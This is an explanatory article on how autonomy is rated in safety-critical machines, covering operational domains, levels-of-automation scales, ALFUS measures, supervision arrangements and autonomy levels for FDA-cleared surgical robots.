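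Complete coverage is also hard to prove. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA's guidance requires proof that the domain has no critical gaps. If a domain has 10 conditions and developers divide each into 5 bands, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. With 20 conditions there are about 95 trillion, far too many to test one by one. Developers can exclude impossible combinations, such as heavy snow at 30°C, if they have recorded how the conditions depend on each other. They still have to argue that the combinations they tested represent the rest.

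### Monitoring the domain

A declared limit has no effect unless someone or something enforces it. This also applies to an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by using software tools and may act outside its assigned environment. Airlines enforce visibility limits in stages. Under European rules, a crew can't descend below 1,000 feet above the airport if the reported visual range is below their minimum. If the range drops below the minimum after they pass that point, they may continue to the decision height, where they must decide whether to land based on what they can see.

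For machine learning, EASA asks for three checks while the system is running:

- The inputs should stay within the design domain, in their distribution as well as their range.
- The outputs should stay within the expected limits of performance.
- The system's confidence in its outputs should stay within a specified level.

The requirement about distribution matters because values that are each acceptable can be rare in combination. An image's brightness and blur may both be within limits, but the developers may have had almost no images with that brightness and blur together. Distributions can also drift over months. If an airline moves its aircraft to a hazier region, each flight may still be within the limits even though the training data no longer represent a typical flight. EASA therefore wants the results of the checks recorded so that developers can find such trends.

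None of these checks is enough alone. A network can assign high confidence to a wrong output, and a range check covers only the conditions that someone thought to list. If the developers of the milling robot had forgotten about old metal in the bone, no sensor would be set up to detect it.

### At the edge of the domain

If a condition is outside the domain before work starts, the safest response is to refuse to begin. A milling robot, for example, should not start cutting if the registration check fails. Once work has begun, the system has to warn people before it reaches the limit, because they need time to take over. If a surgeon needs ten seconds to understand a problem and the tissue can move out of range in two, a warning at the limit comes too late. The developers then have to make the warning earlier, slow the robot down or give it a safe action it can complete by itself.

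The right fallback depends on the function. The milling robot can stop, withdraw the cutter and wait for the team to repeat the registration. Climbing away from the runway works for an airliner only if it has enough fuel for another approach or for a flight to an airport with better weather. Returning control to a person works only if someone is able to take it. An emergency autoland system lands a light aircraft after its pilot collapses, when there may be no one else aboard who can fly. Refusing to work in bad weather would not help the passengers, so the system's developers have to plan for conditions in which they would forbid an ordinary automatic landing.

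## Rating how much the system depends on people

An emergency autoland system has to land the plane without a pilot, while the milling robot has a surgeon beside it whenever it cuts. The best-known scale for this difference rates systems by who makes a decision and who can still stop it.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' arms and sensors. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed ten levels of automation to counter a popular belief that a system was either automated or not. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, though the 1978 report was not meant to provide any.

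| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the job once the person has worked it out and handed it over | Every decision |
| 2 | Works out the options | Choosing one |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Following the suggestion or not |
| 4 | Selects an action | Deciding whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
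| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time for the person to stop it | A veto |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | Reading whatever the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Possibly nothing |

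The biggest change comes between Levels 5 and 6. Suppose the patient's leg shifts and the milling robot plans a new cutting path. At Level 5 the robot waits for approval, so the cutter stays still if the surgeon is talking to the anaesthetist. At Level 6 the robot announces the path and starts cutting unless the surgeon objects in time. At Level 7 it cuts first and reports afterwards, when the cut can't be undone. Engineers often call Level 5 management by consent and Level 6 management by exception.

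At Level 6, the surgeon can veto the robot's action only if there is enough time to do so. Parasuraman and colleagues changed "plenty of time" to a restricted time when they restated the scale in 2000. If the surgeon needs 5 seconds to notice the message, 8 to compare the new path with the old one and 1 to press a button, a veto takes 14 seconds. With a 10-second window, the surgeon will usually be too late, and the robot in effect works at Level 7.

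Waiting for approval can be more dangerous than acting without it. If an aircraft is heading for a hillside and the pilots don't respond, a system that needs their permission to climb can't prevent the crash. A designer choosing between Levels 5 and 6 has to compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from no action.

The computer does the same work at Levels 7 through 9, and only the reporting changes. A manufacturer could therefore raise a machine from Level 7 to Level 8 by removing its automatic report, which would make the machine no more capable and leave people knowing less about what it had done.

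The scale is also a poor fit for machines that share a task with a person. In some bone surgery, the surgeon moves the cutter by hand while a robot keeps it from leaving the planned cavity, so both control the cut at the same time. Shneiderman (2020) proposes rating automation and human control separately, because he wants designers to aim for a high level of both. The ten levels leave little room for that aim, since most steps up the scale reduce the person's role.

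### Four stages instead of one

On the 1978 scale, a milling robot that carries out a surgeon's plan is at Level 1, although it does all the cutting. The 2000 version doesn't help, because Level 1 there means that the computer gives no assistance at all. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that the scale is mainly about choosing and carrying out actions, while machines can also take over the work that comes before a choice. They divided a task into four stages and rated the automation of each from low to high:

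1. *Acquiring information* is sensing and recording data. At a low level a machine may just point a sensor. At a higher level it highlights some of the data, and at a higher level still it filters them, so that people never see the rest.
2. *Analysing information* is combining the data into an estimate or a prediction, such as where an aircraft will be in two minutes.
3. *Deciding* is choosing among possible actions.
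4. *Acting* is carrying out the choice.

The milling robot gets very different ratings at the four stages. The scores below are only illustrative and run from 1 (people do everything) to 10 (the machine does everything).

| Stage | Who does what | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The team scans the leg and touches the bone with a probe, then sensors follow the bone | 5 |
| Analysing it | The computer calculates the registration and the team checks the match | 8 |
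| Deciding | The surgeon chooses the implant and plans the cavity with the help of software | 2 |
| Acting | The robot mills while the surgeon holds down a pedal | 9 |

The average is 24 / 4 = 6. A hypothetical planning program might use the same scan and registration but design the cavity itself and show it on a screen while the surgeon mills by hand. It might score 5, 8, 9 and 2, which also averages 6. The surgeon using the robot knows the plan and has to watch the cutter, while the surgeon using the program controls the cutter but has to judge the software's plan. They need different training and will miss different mistakes, and readers can't tell this from the average.

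Parasuraman and colleagues accepted that their four stages greatly simplify how people think. The boundaries between stages can also be hard to place in a machine. A surgical robot whose sensor tracks the bone during cutting acquires information while it acts, and it may correct its path many times a second. A team can still rate the stages separately if it records which work it counted under each stage.

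### The ALFUS measures of human independence

Neither scale measures how much of a person's time the machine takes. ALFUS has five measures of human independence, and the first is the ratio of human intervention time to mission time. If a robot works for 60 minutes and its operator intervenes for 9 of them, the ratio is 9 / 60 = 15%.

Huang and colleagues consider splitting this time into operating the controls, monitoring, and collecting sensor data. As with the gallbladder robot, the result depends on whether watching counts. An operator who steers for 9 minutes and watches closely for the other 51 has a ratio of 15% if only steering counts, or 100% if watching counts too.

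The second measure is named as a ratio of human planning time to mission time, but it is described as the portion of the mission plan that people prepared in advance. The two can give very different results. If a surgeon spends 15 minutes planning every detail of a 60-minute job, the result is 25% by time and 100% by share of the plan. The time ratio can also exceed 100%, as when a team plans for two hours and then runs the machine for one.

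The third measure is the level at which people give commands. From highest to lowest, they may assign a mission, strategic goals, tactical goals, tasks, a route, autopilot settings or movements of single motors. Near the top, an operator might tell a search drone to find a missing walker. Further down, the operator would give it a list of points to fly through, and at the bottom would move its control surfaces directly. A milling robot that replays a fixed path takes its commands at the route level, third from the bottom, even if nobody touches it during the cutting.

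The fourth measure is workload, and the ALFUS group had not yet explored how others assess it. Possible methods include physiological measurements, tests of how well operators handle a second task at the same time, and the operators' own experience. Huang and colleagues warn that different evaluators can notice different things and that the result depends heavily on training, experience and physical condition. A robot could therefore be rated more independent just because its manufacturer tested it with better operators.

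The fifth measure is who starts communication. At the lowest step, the system relies on people to decide what to communicate. Higher up, it offers them a complete set of options, ranks information by priority, or asks the operator for approval. At the highest step, it identifies the right people and negotiates with them.

This ranking conflicts with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. A robot scores higher on the ALFUS measure when it contacts the right person about the right thing, but it reaches the last levels of the ten-level scale by telling people less. ALFUS participants nevertheless proposed adding the levels developed by Sheridan and his colleagues as another measure, called "robotic independence". If the group averaged it with the others, a system that alerted its operator well would gain points on the existing measure and could lose them on the new one.

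### What a low ratio can hide

A ratio of 15% may indicate a capable machine. Suppose the robot asked for help three times in an hour, the operator spent 3 minutes on each request, and reviewers later found no other moment in the recording when it needed help. The operator then gave all the help the robot needed, and the robot handled the other 51 minutes on its own.

In another case, the review finds that the robot needed help for 24 minutes and the operator gave it for only 9. For the other 15 minutes, the operator was reading messages, or looking at the right screen without recognising the problem. The ratio is still 15%, but the task required 40%, so the operator supplied only 37.5% of the help the robot needed. If the operator had paid less attention, the ratio would have been lower and the robot would have looked more independent.

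The intervention ratio records only the help that people gave, so a team also needs to measure the help that the task required. Someone has to judge this from the recording afterwards, preferably without knowing when the operator stepped in. This takes work, and reviewers may disagree about borderline moments, but without it a team can't tell whether a system with few interventions needed little help or didn't get the help it needed.

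The pattern of interventions matters as well as the total time. Nine minutes in an hour could be a single block, leaving the operator free to do something else for most of the hour. It could also be 54 interruptions of 10 seconds each, about one every 67 seconds, which would leave time for hardly anything else. For work in which both people and robots can take the initiative, Huang and colleagues suggest using *neglect tolerance*, roughly how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. That would distinguish these two cases better than total intervention time does.

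The robot's speed also affects the ratio. If a new version of the robot finishes the same job in 45 minutes and still needs 9 minutes of help, the ratio rises to 20%. The robot then appears to depend more on people, even though they do no more work than before.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A low ratio also describes this kind of job. The operator remains responsible for all 60 minutes, including the 51 in which nothing seems to need attention.

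### Four ways to supervise

Ratios and levels describe the human role in general. A supervisor also has to know what to do at a given moment, and that depends on which of four arrangements applies.

| Arrangement | What the person must see | How fast they must act | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The proposed action and the evidence for it | Before the proposal goes out of date | The machine waits |
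| Watching with an override | The work itself, all the time, and what the machine will do next | Between the first sign of trouble and the harm, often within seconds | The machine carries on |
| Remote supervision on alert | The alert, the present situation and what led to it | Within the time the machine can stay safe by itself | The machine starts its fallback |
| No supervision | Nothing during the task | No deadline | The machine carries on and deals with its own failures |

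*Approving each action* corresponds to Level 5 of the ten-level scale. The situation can change between the proposal and the approval. If a surgeon takes 20 seconds to approve a robot's planned cut in soft tissue, the tissue may have moved, so the robot has to check the plan again before it cuts. Approvals also take up the surgeon's time. If a machine proposes 40 actions an hour and each needs 30 seconds of checking, the surgeon spends 20 minutes of every hour on approvals, an intervention ratio of 33%. Spending only 3 seconds on each proposal would reduce this to 2 minutes, or about 3%, but the surgeon would then be approving proposals largely out of habit.

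In *watching with an override*, the machine acts without asking and the supervisor can step in at any moment. Supervisors have to notice problems themselves, so a view of the present state may not be enough. Suppose the cutter moves at 2 millimetres a second and a nerve lies 4 millimetres beyond the edge of the planned cavity. If the cutter crosses that edge, the surgeon has two seconds to notice, decide and lift a foot from the pedal. A display that shows the next few centimetres of the path gives more warning. Taking over by hand can take longer than stopping, because the controls of a remotely operated arm may not match the arm's position. The two have to match before the operator takes over, or the arm could jump.

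With *remote supervision on alert*, nobody watches continuously. The system, or a separate monitor, alerts a person when something goes wrong. The machine must stay safe on its own while that person notices the alert, opens the connection and works out what has happened. Its fallback must also work if the connection fails, as a drone's automatic return to base does.

This arrangement allows one person to supervise several machines, but the supervisor's time limits how many. If ten drones each need 3 minutes of help an hour, the supervisor is busy half the time on average. Two alerts will still sometimes arrive together, and a storm could cause all ten drones to need help at once. The developers therefore have to work out the longest likely wait as well as the average workload. Supervision also can't be better than the machines' monitoring, because a fault that a machine doesn't detect produces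 no alert.

*No supervision* means that nobody has a duty to watch or respond while the task is running. People still choose the task, set the operational domain and answer for the result, and someone may read the records later, as at Level 7. Reading them can only improve later runs, so the developers need a fallback for every failure they can foresee, and it can't depend on a person taking control. EASA's third level, in which the human user may be remote or absent, could cover both this arrangement and supervision on alert, in which the system has someone to call.

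A single function can combine several arrangements. The surgeon approves the milling robot's path before the cutting starts and then watches with a foot on the pedal. If the leg shifts and the robot calculates a new path halfway through, it could either wait for a new approval or continue under the surgeon's watch. The developers have to decide beforehand which it will do, because a surgeon who expects the robot to wait may not be ready to stop it.

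## Combining the three ratings into one level

If the milling robot has to wait for approval after the leg shifts, its rating for human independence falls, but its ratings for mission and environment stay the same. A team that wants a single level has to combine all three ratings. The ALFUS group worked out how to turn many scores into the three ratings. It also considered turning those three into one number, but was much less confident about that step.

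### From many scores to three ratings

Huang and colleagues describe the calculation in these steps:

1. Choose the measures that apply to the mission and give each a weight.
2. Divide the mission into tasks, and the tasks into smaller ones, until they are small enough to score.
3. Score each of the smallest tasks on every measure.
4. Average the scores to get one result for each task.
5. Average those results to rate the larger task they belong to, and repeat until the whole mission has a rating.

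The team does this separately for mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence.

For the reconnaissance vehicle's move to a safe observation point, the fourth step gives (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. The team then uses this result to score the larger task that includes the move. Suppose the larger task has only one other part, which scores 4.2, and both parts have a weight of 1. The larger task then gets (7.8 + 4.2) / 2 = 6. If the mission's only other main task scores 8, and the weights are again 1, the mission gets (6 + 8) / 2 = 7.

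The move to the observation point scores 7.8, but it would score 7 with equal weights. Most of the difference comes from the larger total weight, since dividing by the sum of the weights would give only 7.1. The larger total weight also allows results above ten points.

A weight of zero causes the opposite problem. It is supposed to mean that a measure is irrelevant, but if the team still counts that measure in the divisor, the result is (6 × 1 + 8 × 0) / 2 = 3, half the score of the only relevant measure. Dividing by the sum of the weights avoids both errors.

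Averaging the scores doesn't remove the effect of how the team divided the work. Suppose a mission has two tasks, one with a single part that scores 8 and one with four parts that score 4 each. Averaging in stages gives (8 + 4) / 2 = 6, while averaging all five parts at once gives 24 / 5 = 4.8. Huang and colleagues also allow a team to score the larger tasks directly, which is the only practical method when a machine is still a concept and nobody can list its smallest tasks. They hadn't yet studied which method is better, or how much a small change in the scores affects the final rating.

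### When the lowest score should count

An average makes sense if a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. But a robot's tactical behaviour depends on how well it perceives its surroundings, so if it scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactical behaviour, the team should use the 2 rather than the average of 5. The same applies whenever one ability depends on another.

Huang and colleagues also mention using the highest score, which suits a team rating a job in order to choose a machine for it. If a job has nine steps rated 2 and one rated 10, the average is 2.8, and a machine chosen on that basis would fail at the hardest step. Similarly, a surgeon removing a gallbladder has to be able to do the most difficult part of the dissection, however many easy steps surround it.

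### The reference table

The ALFUS reference table has eleven levels, from 0 to 10, but only five descriptions for each rating. In brief, they are:

| Level | Mission | Environment | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Several teams work together and plan everything in real time | The most change and risk, and the smallest share of correct choices | Almost no human interaction; the system negotiates with the right people |
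| 7 | A team works together and does much of its planning in real time | Complex, hostile and fast-changing | People set strategic goals and interact for 6–35% of the time |
| 4 | One vehicle does limited planning in real time | Changing but simple | People set tactical goals, approve decisions and interact for 36–65% of the time |
| 1 | Part of a vehicle performs a basic skill | Static and simple | People decide, supply route points and interact for 66–95% of the time |
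| 0 | The simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

The table's last column, "user-defined levels", is empty. Huang and colleagues let users define each level for their own application, so two manufacturers could both follow the table and still disagree about what Level 5 is.

Some machines fit several rows. The surgeon plans the milling robot's whole path, which matches the description of human independence at Level 1. But if watching with a foot on the pedal doesn't count as interaction, the surgeon spends almost none of the cutting time interacting with the robot, which matches Level 10. The team has to decide which part of the description takes priority, and someone who sees only the resulting level won't know which part the team chose.

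### Three systems with the same total

Huang and colleagues ask whether designers could trade one rating against another. They list three profiles, written in the order mission, environment, human independence: (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6). Each adds up to 15. They don't attach machines to these profiles, but it is easy to imagine some:

- (5, 5, 5) could be a rescue robot that searches a damaged building and needs its operator for about half of the work.
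- (2, 5, 8) could be a drone that carries a parcel along a fixed route in changing weather, with very little help.
- (7, 2, 6) could be the milling robot, which does exacting work on a clamped leg while a surgeon watches.

The two machines aren't interchangeable, because the drone can't mill bone and the milling robot would be useless in rubble. If the three ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 10, 91 different profiles add up to 15.

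A total can also conceal danger. Elsewhere in the framework, Huang and colleagues suggest that the risk of a mission grows with the gap between what it requires and what the system can do, and that this gap can lie in any of the three ratings. Suppose a job requires (5, 5, 5) and the only available robot is rated (7, 2, 6). Both total 15, but the robot falls 3 points short on the environment, and its extra 2 points for the mission won't help it recognise a staircase covered in dust.

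An appendix to the framework contains a more developed version of the total. It reduces each rating to a number from 0 to 3 and adds the three numbers to get a level from 0 to 9, with Level 10 reserved for the highest ratings on everything. This avoids ranking the washing machine too high, since it would get only 3 even with a 3 for independence. But a robot that does a complex job in a difficult environment entirely by remote control could get 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, even though it makes no decisions of its own.

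The appendix assumes that every step on each scale is worth the same. Huang and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and they say elsewhere that the distances between levels may vary. Some members of the group suggested a logarithmic scale. If the step from 7 to 8 is much harder than the step from 2 to 3, the sum of the ratings has no clear meaning.

The group generally thought a single index was too simple to convey a system's autonomy, and Huang and colleagues greyed out the index in their diagram of the framework. They still thought it might help designers compare costs and benefits, but hadn't shown that it did.

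### The dispute over levels

Other critics object to levels even when the levels describe only the division of work between people and machines. Their arguments are easier to judge with one example, an airliner approaching a runway. The crew can switch on four features separately. The autopilot steers, the autothrottle sets engine thrust, the flight director shows the pilots where to steer, and the flight management system calculates the route. If each is either on or off, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, though not all are sensible.

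The Defense Science Board objected that a system can be at more than one level at the same time. This aircraft is at two levels when the autothrottle is on and a pilot steers by hand. No single level describes the cockpit correctly then, so thrust and steering need separate grades.

The Board also blamed plans built around levels for producing brittle systems, which work well in expected conditions but need extra people when conditions change. Its example of the staffing problem is military drones. The armed forces had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and it wasn't unusual for 170 people to support a combat air patrol. This is good evidence that drones that can fly themselves still need people, but not that levels are to blame, because the Board itself attributes the problem to demand exceeding what the system was designed for.

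The Board wanted designers to assign each decision to a person or a computer, and also to examine how improving a system in one respect could make it worse in another. One of these trade-offs is between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer applies. On the approach, the flight management system may guide the aircraft precisely towards one runway when controllers have just switched landings to another. The crew then have to reprogram it while they descend. A high level for navigation wouldn't reflect that extra work, so the trade-offs are worth examining even for a function that already has a level.

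Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, support the Board and argue that autonomy has at least two dimensions. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers directed them in detail because a failure would have been so costly. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and the opposite mistake, giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, over-trust. Kim, Anthis and Sebo, in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, likewise find that discussions of robot autonomy rarely go beyond how far a robot operates without human intervention.

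The airliner can have the same problem as the rovers. Suppose its autopilot can land the aircraft, but the airline requires pilots to land by hand. The landing gets a low rating for human independence because the pilots do nearly all the work, even though the autopilot could do it. Grading one function at a time doesn't solve this, so a team has to record what the system can do separately from what people allow it to do.

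Bradshaw and colleagues add seven objections to levels, some of which overlap with the Board's:

- Levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as equivalent.
- It isn't always clear which of two arrangements is higher.
- Autonomy depends on the task and its context.
- Levels encourage people to think of simultaneous activities as a sequence.
- They don't deal with teamwork between people and machines.
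- They don't require a machine to be usable or understandable.
- They give designers too little guidance.

The objection about order is easy to confirm during a landing approach. One crew may steer by hand with the autothrottle on while another uses the autopilot and sets the thrust by hand, and neither arrangement is clearly more automated. The objection about context is weaker when a grade is limited to a stated operational domain. The objection about teamwork is harder to answer. If a pilot raises the nose, the aircraft slows down and the autothrottle adds thrust. Separate grades for steering and thrust don't describe this interaction between pilot and machine, and a pilot who doesn't understand it may be surprised by the aircraft's response.

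Several airlines have tried using levels of automation in the cockpit, according to a 2013 report on flight-deck automation by Abbott, McKenney and Railsback, quoted in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The airlines started with rigid definitions in a simple hierarchy. After using them in training and operations, they concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots select each feature independently. They changed their policies so that pilots could choose the combination that suited the situation. This is stronger evidence than an imagined cockpit, but it concerns levels for the whole set of features and doesn't show that a grade for one feature is useless.

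### Whether levels predict performance

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to an article by David Kaber, an engineer who studies how people work with automation. His article opened a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning say Kaber accepted that experiments on levels give conflicting results, but still found levels handy and didn't want designers to abandon them without a replacement.

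The disagreement is partly about evidence. A 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies of how the degree of automation affects people's performance, workload and awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of these studies used participants other than students. To the results of those four they added their own experiment, in which licensed operators worked in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

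The five studies give 15 correlations between the degree of automation and some outcome, and 12 of them are zero. Of the other three, one links more automation to worse routine performance, one to better routine performance, and one, from the nuclear experiment, to better awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence that levels predict performance in complex work, but accept that levels may predict it in simple work.

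The zeros don't prove that levels have no effect, because the method ranks outcomes as different only if the difference is statistically significant, and a small study can miss a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about this ranking method. Even so, a designer of a cockpit or an operating theatre can't assume that results from students apply to pilots and surgeons.

Kaber's remedy is to describe the levels in more detail. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) repeats his view that designers need descriptions of how people respond at each level, and gives the SAE scale for cars as an example of a scale that researchers could specify further. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone could collect enough data. For the approach, testing all 16 combinations of features in good and bad weather,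 with new and experienced crews, would take 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 sets of trials, and testing faults would add more.

Other defenders think the existing idea is sound if people apply it more carefully. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) proposes both simplifying and elaborating the model to meet some of Kaber's concerns. The model describes a trade-off in which more automation tends to improve routine performance but makes it harder for people to take over when the automation fails. MITRE, a US research organisation, supports the claim about takeovers by citing a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris that compared five arrangements, from manual work to full automation. People did worst after a failure if they had been using full automation. This gives a designer a reason to test how well pilots take over from the autopilot on the approach, but it doesn't establish how long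 a particular crew will need.

Mica Endsley, who has studied situation awareness in aviation, also answers the complaint about a single level, using a grid in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. The grid has functions along one side and levels, from fully manual to full autonomy, along the other, and the level for each task can change over time. During an approach, for example, thrust could be near full autonomy and steering near fully manual, and steering would move up when the pilot switched on the autopilot. The grid describes the cockpit much better than one digit does, but it loses the simplicity that made levels attractive. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that such refinements could end in a separate description for every situation, with no general predictions.

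On this evidence, levels are useful for describing how people and machines divide a particular function, but designers shouldn't rely on them to predict how well the two will work together, which requires trials with the people who will use the system.

### Reporting a profile with its conditions

A team can act on most of these criticisms by reporting the three ratings separately and stating the conditions behind them. For the imagined milling robot, the record might look like this:

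| Entry | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Function | Milling the cavity for a hip implant, from the first cut to withdrawing the cutter |
| Operational domain | Adult patient, recent scan, leg clamped, registration checked, no old metal in the bone |
| Mission complexity | 7, with the lowest and highest scores listed beside it |
| Environmental complexity | 2, as long as the leg stays clamped |
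| Human independence | 6, with a note that watching didn't count as interaction |
| Abilities people don't allow it to use | Following a new path without approval if the leg shifts |
| Supervisor's part | The surgeon approves the path, watches the cutter and can stop it with the pedal |
| Fallback | The robot stops and withdraws, and the surgeon repeats the registration or finishes by hand |

The team can then label this record "Level 6 for milling". Since an ALFUS autonomy level refers only to human independence, the team doesn't need to add or average the three ratings. The label should always appear with the full profile, (7, 2, 6), and a reference to the conditions.

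Two profiles can be ranked without weights if one is at least as high in every rating and higher in at least one. A robot rated (7, 5, 8) ranks above one rated (5, 5, 5), but this rule doesn't rank (5, 5, 5) against (7, 2, 6). A buyer choosing between those two has to compare each rating with what the job requires.

The record also shows when a label is out of date. If the hospital later allows the robot to follow a new path without approval, the team has to rate the robot's independence again and check whether the surgeon can still stop it in time, even though the robot hasn't changed.

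## Grading surgical robots

Most people who write about surgical robots rate autonomy with a single number from 0 to 5 rather than a full profile with its conditions. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), a two-page editorial in *Science Robotics*, proposed the scale to start a discussion. Cars already had levels of this kind, but medical robots had none. Later surgical scales have kept the six levels but changed some of the definitions.

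### The six levels

| Level | What the robot does | What separates it from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or supports the surgeon's hand, for example by keeping a tool inside a permitted area | Does the robot add anything to the surgeon's own movement? |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a task that the surgeon has started, such as a row of stitches along a line the surgeon chose | Can the surgeon let go of the controls during the task? |
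| 3, conditional autonomy | Works out strategies, from which the surgeon chooses or which the surgeon approves | Does the robot work out how to do the task? |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises | Does the robot decide what to do? |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Can the robot manage without a doctor? |

A robot is still at Level 0 if it shrinks the surgeon's movements, turning 5 centimetres at the hand into 1 centimetre at the instrument, because the result is the movement the surgeon wanted.

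The step from Level 1 to Level 2 is the easiest to check, because an observer could see it by watching the surgeon's hands. The surgeon steers the robot continuously at Level 1, but at Level 2 only starts the task, monitors it and intervenes if necessary.

Level 3 is harder to place because it adds two conditions. The robot works out its own strategies and, according to Yang and colleagues, can perform a task "without close oversight". A robot that plans its own cut but needs a surgeon to watch the whole time meets only the first. The step to Level 4 is also vague. Yang and colleagues compare a Level 4 robot to a trainee who operates under a senior surgeon, but if the senior surgeon has to approve every decision beforehand, the robot is hard to distinguish from one at Level 3.

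Yang and colleagues thought that some medical devices had already reached Level 3 by 2017. They considered Level 5 science fiction.

### Four functions

Manufacturers have a more detailed guide in a technical report numbered IEC TR 60601-4-1. IEC (2017), the International Electrotechnical Commission, prepared it with the International Organization for Standardization to help makers of medical equipment manage risk. The report treats autonomy as a matter of degree. As Nagy and Haidegger explain, the degree depends on the machine's part in four functions:

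- *Monitoring* is following the state of the patient and the task.
- *Generating* is working out possible actions.
- *Selecting* is choosing one of them.
- *Executing* is carrying it out.

Parasuraman and colleagues treated deciding as a single stage. The IEC report splits it into generating options and selecting among them, which is useful in surgery because a machine often does one part and a person the other. If the patient's leg shifts, for example, the milling robot might calculate three new cutting paths and let the surgeon pick one.

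An annex to the report gives three example methods of classification: descriptive, binary and weighted. If each of the four functions belongs either to a person or to the machine, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, which is more than six levels can represent. One combination the levels leave out is the planning program that designs a cavity for a surgeon to mill by hand, because on the six-level scale a machine's planning counts only if the machine also executes tasks.

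The IEC report also covers autonomy in devices that few people would call robots, such as an automated external defibrillator, which is one of its worked examples. According to the report, every medical robot has some degree of autonomy, so a "Level 0 robot" isn't a robot by that rule. The heading of the report's teleoperation example uses the term "robotically-assisted surgical equipment" instead of "robot".

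IEC published the document as guidance, because it considered the field too new and fast-changing for a general standard.

### The robots on the US market

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used the four functions to define the six levels more precisely. They named the result Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR) and applied it to robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023.

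The team collected records from two FDA databases of decisions about devices and from a third database of device identifiers, most recently in December 2023. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand, and the team then reviewed 6,445 full reports. Many reports described versions or accessories of the same machine, so the researcher grouped 1,620 of them into 49 robots. The team left out machines that treat patients without an incision, such as radiation therapy robots.

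| LASR level | Division of work | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The surgeon does all four functions, with the robot's help in executing and monitoring | 42 (86%) | 13 |
| 2 | The robot executes and monitors preprogrammed actions, using information from the surgeon | 4 (8%) | 3 |
| 3 | The robot also generates plans for the particular patient, and the surgeon selects or revises one | 3 (6%) | 3 |
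| 4 | The robot also selects the best plan, and the surgeon approves it and supervises | 0 | |
| 5 | The robot needs no approval and handles every complication | 0 | |

One of the Level 2 machines, AquaBeam, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after the surgeon completes a treatment map. The Level 3 machines are TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants; ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants; and Mona Lisa, which proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide.

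Lee and colleagues grade each machine by its highest capability, which can misrepresent how people use it. CorPath GRX, a robot that guides instruments through blood vessels, is at Level 2 because it has a set of automated movements, although its operator also steers it with a joystick.

The review describes a gradual shift towards more automation since 2017. The evidence for this is thin, because only three of the Level 2 robots were first cleared in 2017 or later. Two of the three Level 3 robots were first cleared in 2011 and the third in 2015, so no new robot entered at that level during the last eight years the review covers. Lee and colleagues also grouped older versions of a robot with the newest one, so the clearance date listed for a robot may be that of its first version, while the level is that of its latest.

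In their account, the FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because it holds that every system it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. This view is hard to reconcile with TSolution One, which mills bone while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor.

Clearances since then would change the totals only slightly. In 2024 the FDA cleared da Vinci 5, the newest version of Intuitive's teleoperated robot, and allowed another teleoperated robot, CMR Surgical's Versius, onto the US market. The review's method would count da Vinci 5 under the existing da Vinci entry and add Versius to Level 1 as a new robot. The FDA also cleared Hydros, a successor to AquaBeam with software that proposes a treatment plan for the surgeon to adjust. This software could move the AquaBeam entry from Level 2 to Level 3.

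### Grading three machines

Someone who wants to grade a surgical robot can follow these steps:

1. Name the function.
2. Record who monitors, generates, selects and executes.
3. Find the level whose definition matches that record.
4. Rate the task and the environment separately.

The table does this for the da Vinci robot, TSolution One and ARTAS iX, up to the third step.

| | da Vinci | TSolution One | ARTAS iX |
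|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Moving instruments inside the body | Milling bone for an implant | Harvesting hair follicles from the scalp |
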